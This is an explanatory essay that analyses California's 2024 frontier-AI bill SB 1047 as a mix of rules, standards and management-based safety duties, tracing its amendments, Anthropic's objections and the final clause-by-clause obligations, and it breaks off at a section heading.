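# California's SB 1047 as a mix of goal-based and prescriptive AI safety regulation

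## Two ways to write a safety law, and what SB 1047 set out to regulate

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a bill analysis from June, the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other business associations opposed it. The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final, amended version on 28 August, and the Senate did so the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

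People who debate laws like SB 1047 often ask whether they are too prescriptive, but the word combines two separate issues. One is whether a law specifies means or ends. A prescriptive law tells a company what to do, such as fit a particular valve or run a particular test. A goal-based law names a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. In slides on regulatory design, Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes means-based commands as orders to take or avoid an action, and ends-based ones as those that "mandate the achievement or avoidance of certain ends".

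Requirements also differ in when they get their content. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts. For example, anyone can read a 72-hour deadline for reporting an accident and know what it requires. A standard, such as "reasonable care", gets its content later, when a judge or regulator applies it to a case.

These two distinctions cross, as some made-up commands show:

| | Rule (content fixed beforehand) | Standard (content settled case by case) |
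|---|---|---|
| Means | "Carry 20 lifeboats" | "Carry suitable lifeboats" |
| End | "Emit no more than 50 milligrams of dust per cubic metre" | "Do not pollute unreasonably" |

A shipowner required to carry suitable lifeboats must use lifeboats, even if the owner has thought of something better, but may not know how many are enough. A factory subject to the dust limit can use any filter or process it likes and knows whether it has complied. Whether a law prescribes the means is therefore separate from how precise it is. Companies that complain of uncertainty and companies that complain of rigidity are objecting to different properties, sometimes of the same clause.

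The usual vocabulary makes this hard to see. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, concluded in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries that people use the labels "prescriptive" and "performance-based" in inconsistent and misleading ways. The report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* keeps the split between means and ends and adds another, between commands aimed at one contributor to a problem (micro) and those aimed at the whole problem (macro). An order to fit a particular valve is micro-means, a dust limit is micro-ends, and a general duty not to cause harm is macro-ends. The fourth category, macro-means, matters a good deal for AI.

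### Making companies plan

Some laws require a company to write its own safety plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, called this management-based regulation and distinguished it from two more familiar forms by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. Technology-based regulation applies when the firm acts, and dictates equipment or procedures. Performance-based regulation applies at the output stage and sets a required result.

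Food safety is the clearest example. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every step of processing, identify the "critical control points" where they can reduce those hazards, set and monitor a limit at each point, and correct the process when it breaches a limit. The plant chooses the limits and needs no advance approval for its plan, but inspectors may read the plan and records and take their own samples. A plant can break the law by having an inadequate plan or by shipping contaminated food. Federal rules for chemical plants work in a similar way. Regulators began to develop them after the 1984 accident at Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Each firm analyses what could go wrong in each process, writes operating procedures, certifies them every year and audits its compliance every three years.

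Laws that require a firm to write a plan differ in whether the firm must follow it. A Massachusetts statute on toxic chemicals required firms to write plans but not to carry them out. SB 1047 was stricter and would have required a developer to follow its written safety and security protocol.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense where government cannot easily measure the outcome it cares about and where firms are too varied, or change too quickly, for one set of technical instructions. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) fits the first condition well, because nobody can measure how far a laboratory has lowered the chance of an event that has never happened. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) defends management-based regulation for AI mainly because AI is so diverse, ranging from movie recommendations to self-driving cars. That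 is a good reason for AI at large but a weaker one for the narrow class of models that SB 1047 aimed at, which a handful of companies build in broadly similar ways. For those models, the speed of change is a better argument, because instructions that suit this year's models may not suit next year's.

The evidence that mandatory planning works comes from other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite reductions in toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules took effect. Those harms are frequent enough to count before and after a rule is introduced. No comparable record exists for rare catastrophes. Coglianese and Lazer also warned that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public goal if the regulator cannot make them take that goal seriously while planning.

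Because these laws leave firms so much freedom, writers sometimes classify them as "performance-based", which The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) calls a mislabelling. The distinction matters because a firm that writes a sound plan and follows it has satisfied a planning requirement even if something then goes wrong, but has breached a law that forbids that outcome. The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine management requirements with narrower commands about particular hazards. Coglianese and Crum give the example of an AI law that could require a risk management system and also require chatbots to answer requests for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

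### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) starts from the premise that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to use. To write a rule, somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Under a standard, the people subject to it must guess what it requires, and a court must then work that out for each case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature wants developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. A detailed testing rule costs $1 million in research and hearings to write, and checking each model against it costs $10,000. A standard such as "test your models adequately" costs $100,000 to write, but applying it to each model costs another $100,000 in lawyers, experts and court time. With three models, the rule costs $1.03 million and the standard $400,000. With fifty, the rule costs $1.5 million and the standard $5.1 million.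 The two cost the same at ten models, because the rule saves $90,000 per model and costs $900,000 more to write.

So rules are worth the effort of drafting when the same conduct recurs often, as it does with speeding or tax returns. They are less worthwhile when the technology changes. If the testing rule is outdated after a year and has applied to only six models, it never saves enough work to justify drafting it. By this reasoning, a law for a few companies doing new things should lean toward standards.

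Kaplow had a further consideration, though, and it pulls the other way. Where people can find out cheaply what a rule demands, their conduct is more likely to follow it than to follow a standard whose content arrives only after they have acted. With ordinary accidents, early court cases can teach everybody else what reasonable care means. With a catastrophe the first case may be the one the law existed to prevent. (He also kept timing apart from detail. A rule may be crude and a standard may call for a very fine-grained judgement, so "rule" does not simply mean "long and complicated".)

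### Principles first, rules later

While SB 1047 was before the Assembly, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), mostly at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, applied this older literature to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. They advised policymakers to begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to keep risks to an acceptable level, and to add specific rules as good practice emerges. This advice came with the conditions that regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that governments urgently build the expertise to do so. They suggested that developers submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) before deployment, and that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. They thought some requirements could be rules from the start, including the categories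 of information that developers must report.

Their scheme has a single scale, from specific to abstract, so it mixes the two distinctions in the table above. They list "drive at a reasonable speed" as a principle and give crash testing of cars as an example of principle-based regulation. But the speed requirement is a vague command about conduct, while a crash test with a numerical pass mark is a precise command about results. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether "goal-based", "performance-based" and "management-based" mean the same thing.

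The advice rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues set out openly:

1. The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are immature, and a rigorous science of testing models for dangerous capabilities does not yet exist.
3. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, since they employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them full access to the models.
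4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators lack expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
7. Frontier developers are few and rich enough to bear legal uncertainty.

As Schuett and colleagues admit, the assumption about incentives does not clearly support the conclusion. If companies will not act in the public interest, perhaps nobody should trust them to interpret a principle, but such companies would also game a rule. The mismatch between their incentives and the public interest does support close oversight. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the claim that judging is easier than writing. A regulator who cannot tell a good safety case from a poor one cannot enforce a principle. Schuett and colleagues suggest filling gaps in expertise by asking independent specialists, which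 works only if enough specialists exist outside the companies.

They concede that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of the assumptions is open to dispute. They expect it to suit a world where adequate safety measures exist and lawmakers can specify them, people outside the companies can innovate on safety about as well as the companies can, and legal certainty is a main aim. Such rules might list permitted training methods or prohibited capabilities. Regulation does not always start with principles. In their own historical comparison, US nuclear regulation began with concrete rules from in-house experts and later moved toward principles.

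Later writers have argued for both approaches. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, cites the 2024 proposal and recommends principles-based requirements for frontier developers in the UK. One reason it gives is that companies might leave the British market rather than meet new demands, so the law should build on what many of them already do.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in mid-2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the opposing case for a "rules-based" federal law. It does not respond to the Oxford proposal by name, but its evidence bears on whether companies can be left to decide how to meet a general principle. ARI writes that over the previous two years all three leading developers retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them, and no outside standard prevented it. If that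 is right, a law that only holds developers to their own plans is weak, because they can rewrite the plans.

The two positions are closer than their labels suggest. ARI complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks "adequately", and adequacy is a standard in Kaplow's sense. Both camps also want outside verification, but they disagree about who should set the specific requirements. Schuett and colleagues would let developers write these first and have regulators correct them, while ARI would give government the final say over the safety standards.

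### Covered models and critical harm

SB 1047 required developers of "covered models", rather than all AI developers, to guard against "critical harm". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines both terms exactly.

A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would reasonably assess this cost using average market prices for cloud computing when training began. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, created another covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

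From 1 January 2027 California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the numbers of operations by regulation, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the models the bill covered as so advanced that none was yet known to exist.

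The 10^26 threshold also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says most AI thresholds rely on computing power and cites SB 1047 as a case where lawmakers used training cost. Neither computing power nor training cost measures danger directly, a weakness Newsom would use to justify his veto.

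"Critical harm" meant any of four kinds of harm that a covered model, or a derivative such as a copy, caused or "materially enabled":

1. The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
2. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it.
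3. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and causes death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss. The conduct must also be such that, if a human did it, it would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would count as soliciting or aiding one.
4. Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

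The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to do the harm. A third exclusion covered harm that did not come from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model. The $500 million figure is a rule, but the bill did not define "mass casualties" or attach a number to it, and a court would have had to decide case by case what counted as comparably grave.

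## How the developer's duty changed between February and August 2024

The Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024. Many changes were clarifications, but some altered what a developer had to show about a model's safety, to whom, and when.

### The positive safety determination

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, required the developer of a covered model to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A hazardous capability meant the ability to enable harms much like the critical harms described above that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that people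 might make to the model after training. If it could still exclude the possibility, it could make a "positive safety determination".

In deciding, the developer had to incorporate all "covered guidance". This included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. It also included industry best practices and the standards of outside bodies. The developer then sent the Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, that gave the basis for its conclusion. It did not need the Division's approval to start training.

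As a shortcut, the bill also let a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark (a standard test of ability) than another model that already had a determination. The developer could also use a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities for the comparison.

A developer that could not make the determination took on the full duties. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, implement all covered guidance, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify tests, and the results that would rule out hazardous capabilities, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not begin training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it ran the tests. If the results were good enough, it could make the determination then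 and drop most of the duties. Otherwise, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release and certify its compliance every year.

The March version kept this structure. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, it also treated a developer that made a good faith error as compliant if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

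A hypothetical developer, Larkspur, plans to spend $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A larger rival has already trained a stronger model, tested it and made a positive safety determination. Under the March text, Larkspur can forecast that its model will score below the rival's on every relevant benchmark, send the Division a certificate saying so, and start training without writing a protocol or building a shutdown capability. It must still report safety incidents within 72 hours. If the finished model unexpectedly beats the rival's on one benchmark, Larkspur must report the error and stop operating the model until it has taken on the full duties or found another basis for a positive safety determination.

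On 16 April the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so that a developer "may" rather than "shall" decide whether its model qualified. The test for qualifying stayed the same. The amendments also narrowed covered guidance by dropping the standards of outside bodies and the practices that academic and nonprofit experts recognised.

On 5 June, the California Legislature changed the test so that developers had to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had one. Under the new text, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The amendment also introduced the $100 million minimum for training cost.

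### Why the exemption disappeared

The exemption made up for the crudeness of the computing threshold. A model can take more than 10^26 operations to train and still be no help to anyone building a weapon, and the exemption let its developer avoid most of the duties by showing this. Only companies with the strongest models would have had to make this case from scratch. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post about the 5 June amendments, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the exemption for dealing with harmless models that the threshold caught. He wrote that a developer behind the frontier only had to point out that it was behind.

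Two weeks later, in the analysis for its 18 June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption. The analysis quoted an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that a developer must train a model to learn whether it is dangerous, yet could not train it until the developer had decided that it was safe. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether.

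The bill did not require developers to have the exemption before training a model. The Chamber was right that a developer cannot test a model that does not exist, but a developer could train under the full duties, test the finished model and claim the exemption afterwards. Developers like Larkspur could also use the shortcut to decide in advance. The exemption would therefore seldom have helped a company training the most powerful model yet, which is a much smaller problem than a ban.

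The committee added its own argument that exempting some models above the computing threshold completely made little sense, because the bill was based on the idea that all such models are inherently risky. But the same analysis also acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". The committee's solution was to let the Frontier Model Division change the computing thresholds from 2027. The state would then set the same thresholds for all developers, instead of each developer judging its own model.

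A better argument for removing the exemption than either of these is that each developer would have decided for itself whether most of the law applied to it, and commercial pressure would have pushed it to claim the exemption. Letting developers rely on each other's determinations could also have spread mistakes. If the rival in the example had tested its model badly, Larkspur and every other company that relied on the rival's determination would have skipped the safeguards too. On the other hand, perjury is a serious threat, and an unreasonable determination would not have protected a developer. Removing the exemption added work for companies with harmless models, and whether it made the public safer depends on how many dangerous models would have been wrongly exempted, which nobody could know in 2024.

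Under the committee's text, every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol before training. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and to identify tests sufficient to give that assurance. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. Earlier drafts required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee thought this might only oblige them to try, so it replaced the wording with a plain prohibition.

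Larkspur therefore loses its shortcut in June. It can still cite the rival's stronger model as evidence that its own is safe, but it must now include that evidence in a full protocol. It also has to build a shutdown capability, put senior staff in charge of compliance, send the protocol to the Division and certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

### The Frontier Model Division

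In the February text, the Division would have reviewed developers' annual certificates, published summaries of them, advised the state's Attorney General on possible violations, accredited outside certifiers and charged fees to cover its costs. It would also have drafted model jury instructions and advised on when an AI incident might amount to a state of emergency. It would have had no power to license models, and only the Attorney General could have sued developers.

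The Division's most important power was to issue guidance and standards, including more specific requirements under the developers' duties. Its guidance would in effect have bound developers subject to the full duties, because they had to implement all covered guidance. The Division could also set further criteria that every protocol had to meet. The bill started with a broad test of safety and let a state office turn it into detailed rules, which is close to the sequence that Schuett and colleagues recommended.

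Under the June amendments, developers only had to "consider" the Division's guidance, and the Division could no longer add criteria for protocols. But besides its new power over the thresholds, the Division would also accredit auditors. From 2028, no developer could release a covered model without a certificate of compliance from one of these auditors. Because the Division's powers were substantial, the committee placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, academia and the open-source community.

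### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models and was one of the companies the bill would have regulated, wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, offering to support the bill if the Legislature amended it. Anthropic agreed that AI might soon enable catastrophes, that companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent them, and that frontier developers should have safety and security protocols. It already had a similar document, its Responsible Scaling Policy.

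Anthropic's main complaint was about "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement". The state could sue a developer for large penalties because its protocol was inadequate, even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic said this might suit a mature industry, but best practices in AI safety were still a matter of original research. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own policy, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a state office with no experience of building frontier models could easily be wrong about what works, and could lock the industry into poor practices.

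Anthropic proposed a different framework with three parts:

1. Developers must write and publish a protocol, but the state does not prescribe or enforce its contents.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state enforces only honesty and transparency. It checks that companies publish their protocols and do not misrepresent how far they follow them.
3. If a catastrophe does occur, and a protocol that fell short of best practices materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability, even if somebody else misused the model.

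The letter's detailed requests allowed slightly more enforcement than this summary. They would also have let the state act against a company that failed to implement its protocol, or act over an imminent catastrophic risk.

Parts of the bill were prescriptive about means. It required a shutdown capability and a report within 72 hours, and it specified much of what a protocol had to contain. Anthropic objected to some of these details, including the requirement that outsiders be able to reproduce tests. But the central duty was to provide "reasonable assurance", and a developer could choose its own tests and safeguards as long as they were good enough. By July, developers only had to consider the Division's guidance, which had been the most prescriptive part of the bill.

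Anthropic's objection was largely about who would judge whether a protocol was good enough, and when. Its own proposal also relied on a broad standard, since someone would have to decide whether a protocol had fallen short of best practices. A court would decide that after a catastrophe, instead of the Attorney General and a court deciding beforehand with advice from the Division. Anthropic had some reason to call the bill's approach prescriptive. A developer that ignored official guidance would have struggled to persuade a judge that its protocol gave reasonable assurance, so optional guidance might have become compulsory in practice.

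Anthropic's plan relied on liability after a catastrophe, but it was meant to work in advance, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. An obvious objection is that such liability comes too late. The Assembly committee's June analysis had quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late", but that warning was about waiting to regulate at all.

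But the threat of liability is weak when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $2 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so a $10 million safeguard that removes the risk is well worth buying. Yet the company can lose no more than its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million, and on purely financial grounds it will not buy the safeguard. (Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but Anthropic's July letter did not propose it.)

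Liability also works badly on companies that do not believe in the danger. Anthropic saw it as an advantage that such companies could choose not to guard against risks they doubted, "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

### The August amendments

Wiener responded with amendments on 15 August, as the bill left the Appropriations Committee. Nathan Calvin summarised them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

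The amendments changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable assurance depends on how much confidence the evidence supports, and the science of testing was so immature that a developer might do everything sensible and still be unable to give it. That developer could now comply, because reasonable care depends on how the developer behaved, although the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk remained. Neither standard specifies a method. A critic quoted in SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* asked of the new wording, "Who evaluates this? A government board?" A court would have made the final decision under either wording.

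The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. The existing Government Operations Agency took over updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and writing regulations for auditors. The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine. Developers would send statements of compliance to the Attorney General, but not under penalty of perjury, and publish their protocols with sensitive parts removed.

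Enforcement also changed. The February and June drafts limited injunctions to cases of harm or imminent risk but did not limit civil penalties in this way. Under the California Legislature's final text, the Attorney General could seek penalties only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Injunctions no longer had an express limit, but Calvin pointed out that existing California law allows them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so they would still have been hard to obtain.

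Developers no longer had to specify their exact tests before training. They still needed a testing procedure before training began, but could record the specific tests and results later, before release. Calvin explained that testing is iterative, and a developer may not know at the outset which tests it will need. Anthropic had made a similar point in July, noting that training can last several months.

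The August text is less burdensome for Larkspur than the June one. Larkspur can adjust its tests as it learns about the model, and it faces a civil penalty for a weak protocol only if the violation leads to harm or imminent danger. The penalty could then reach 10% of its computing cost ($15 million) for a first violation and 30% ($45 million) for a later one. But Larkspur is still much worse off than in March, because the amendments did not restore the exemption. It must write and publish a full protocol and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year, however far its model trails the frontier.

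Anthropic got many of the changes it had requested, but some only in part:

| Anthropic's request in July | Outcome in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Division and let an existing agency only raise the thresholds | Division abolished, but the agency also received powers over guidance and audits |
| Narrow enforcement before harm | Penalties narrowed, but injunctions still available |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
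| Publish protocols, with redactions | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Drop the rule on uniform pricing for AI models and computing | Adopted |
| Relax the demand for precise, reproducible tests | Later deadline, but outsiders must still be able to repeat the tests |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
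| Confine whistleblower rules to direct employees and to issues with the protocol | Mostly refused; contractors' staff stayed covered |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assessed the amended bill in a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) called it "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. It expected compliance to be feasible for companies like itself. It still worried that developers could be judged before any harm occurred, because auditors would have to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care, under binding rules from the Government Operations Agency. Anthropic also thought the Attorney General might overuse injunctions.

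In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz thought many of the late changes were improvements but a few of the compromises with Anthropic weakened the bill's protections somewhat. Anthropic suggested in its August letter that a prescriptive framework might make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. It cited aerospace and cars as industries where such frameworks often work.

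## What the final bill required, clause by clause

The bill that reached Governor Newsom mixed rules, standards and planning duties. The California Legislature put most of them in one section, 22603, which follows a model from the preparations for training through to release and yearly checks. This table groups the main duties by type:

| Type | Duty | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Be able to shut down the model promptly, including its training and every copy the developer controls | 22603(a)(2) |
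| Rule | Keep the full protocol, test records and audit reports for as long as the model is available, plus five years | 22603(a)(5), (b)(2), (e)(5) |
| Rule | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 | 22603(e) |
| Rule | Send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first release, and every year | 22603(f), (h) |
| Rule | Report a safety incident within 72 hours | 22603(g) |
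| Rule | Check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model (for operators of computing clusters) | 22604 |
| Standard | Protect the model with reasonable cybersecurity | 22603(a)(1) |
| Standard | Take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place | 22603(a)(8), (b)(3) |
| Standard | Take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable to it | 22603(b)(4) |
| Standard | Do not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 22603(c) |
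| Management-based | Write, follow, review and publish a safety and security protocol | 22603(a)(3)–(7) |
| Management-based | Assess before release whether the model could cause a critical harm | 22603(b)(1) |
| Management-based | Re-evaluate procedures and safeguards every year | 22603(d) |

### The fixed rules

Even the rule requiring developers to be able to shut down their models did not prescribe a specific method, according to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the final text. The rule covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company that published its model for anyone to download did not have to be able to shut down the copies on other people's computers.

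The 72-hour deadline was exact, but working out when it began took judgement. It ran from when the developer learned of a safety incident, or had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had happened. An incident could be a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of the model, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use to cause or enable a critical harm, but it counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. If a model had run a few commands that nobody requested, its developer would have had to decide whether this made a critical harm, such as mass casualties, more likely before knowing whether the deadline applied.

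The bill was most prescriptive toward companies that rent out computing power. These duties covered operators of clusters that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second, fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. It also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing. These steps resemble the identity checks that banks make on new customers, which gave lawmakers a template they lacked for making frontier models safe.

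### Careful conduct and remaining risk

Reasonable care is a standard for conduct. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, complained that most approaches to AI safety focus on the technology and neglect the people who design, test and maintain it. Negligence law starts with those people, so a court would look at what the developer knew, which tests it ran and what it did about the results.

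The ban on release in 22603(c) depended instead on the danger that remained after the developer took precautions. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical developer with a $150 million model, tests it thoroughly and adds the best known safeguards, but finds that users can still bypass them to get workable instructions for a biological weapon. Larkspur has taken reasonable care, but the ban would prevent it from releasing the model. The ban also covered any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, so Larkspur could not use the model for other work inside the company either.

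This clause was the most goal-based in the bill and also the vaguest. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which is circular. The Legislature listed factors for judging reasonable care but none for judging whether a risk was unreasonable. A court would probably have weighed the danger against the model's benefits and the cost of reducing the danger further, which would have made the two tests more similar in practice.

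### The protocol

The safety and security protocol turned these broad duties into commitments that an outsider could check. By definition, it had to make compliance with its own terms a condition of training, running or even possessing the model. Mowshowitz joked that under the definition alone, Meta could submit a protocol that committed it only to laughing at safety. The requirements in 22603(a)(3)–(7) ruled that out. A developer had to:

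1. Write down, before training, protections and procedures that would amount to reasonable care if it carried them out successfully.
2. State its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for the company or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them.
3. Choose a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure had to deal with later changes, such as fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards, and with the possibility that somebody might use the model to create another dangerous one.
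4. Describe how it would put its safeguards in place, when it would order a full shutdown and how it could change the protocol.
5. Follow the protocol as written, with senior staff responsible for compliance.
6. Keep a full copy with the dates of any revisions, review it every year, and publish a redacted version. The Attorney General could demand the full text.

The developer chose the tests, the safeguards and the results that would stop a release, but the bill then required it to follow those choices. Suppose Larkspur commits in its protocol to having biologists ask the model 200 laboratory questions, and to not releasing the model if it answers more than 60% correctly. Legislators didn't set that limit, but Larkspur would break the law if it released the model after a score of 64%, even if it had a good argument that the model was safe.

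Because a company had to follow its own protocol, Larkspur would have a reason to promise little and might prefer a limit of 95%. But the protocol had to be good enough to amount to reasonable care, so promising too little could itself be a violation. Every year a senior officer also had to send the Attorney General an assessment of the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent a critical harm even if the company complied with it.

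Larkspur could also change the limit later, but it would have to follow its own amendment procedure and publish the new version within 30 days. A company that relaxed its limit the day before a release might therefore not have to tell the public until weeks afterwards. A court could at least have seen what had happened from the dated revisions.

### How a court would judge reasonable care

Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for a court:

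- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

All four were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer with an excellent protocol could still lose, and one with a mediocre protocol could win.

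Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Under SB 1047, comparing companies' protocols could have raised standards, because one company's improvement would make its rivals' protocols look worse. It could also have protected a complacent industry, since a weak protocol looks acceptable beside other weak ones.

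According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the accepted published standard includes a plan to halt work on unacceptably risky systems, but many frontier developers do not appear to follow this recommendation. The paper argues that this may breach their duty of care even if their competitors do the same. SB 1047 left room for that conclusion, because developers also had to consider outside standards and a comparison with rivals did not settle whether they had met their duty.

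One common way to explain reasonable care is a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 decision about a sunken barge. A person should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the loss it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Larkspur could spend $20 million on more testing and repairs to cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected loss by $50 million, so skipping the work would be careless. If it would cut the chance only to 0.9%, the expected loss would fall by $10 million, and a reasonable company could decline to do it.

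In a real case, the two sides' experts would disagree about those percentages, and no record of past disasters could show who was right. The four factors partly avoid this problem because a court can find that a company ignored its own protocol, or did much less than its rivals, without deciding whether the risk fell by 0.5 or 0.1 percentage points.

### Penalties and injunctions

For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the bill capped civil penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Both caps are far below the $500 million of damage that could count as a critical harm. But the Attorney General could also have sought monetary damages, punitive damages and legal fees. A court could have disregarded a corporate structure set up to avoid liability, such as a rich group's use of a subsidiary with few assets.

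The bill allowed penalties only when there was harm or imminent danger, though the harm did not have to be a critical harm. It set no such condition for injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it), which left only the irreparable-injury test Calvin described.

The most precise rules for developers were therefore hard to enforce on their own. If Larkspur had reported an incident after five days instead of three, and no harm or imminent danger resulted, the Attorney General could not have obtained a civil penalty and would have struggled to justify an injunction. Cluster operators could be fined even when no harm occurred, but the fines were capped at $50,000 for a first violation, and Mowshowitz worried that an operator might choose to pay.

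Mowshowitz also found it "rather scary" that serious fines would come only after large harms. He thought the bill's main strength was transparency. Outsiders could read a company's protocol, point out its weaknesses and pressure the company, and victims could later use the protocol as evidence in ordinary lawsuits. This works best when the published version is informative, but developers could redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public.

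### Who would have added the details

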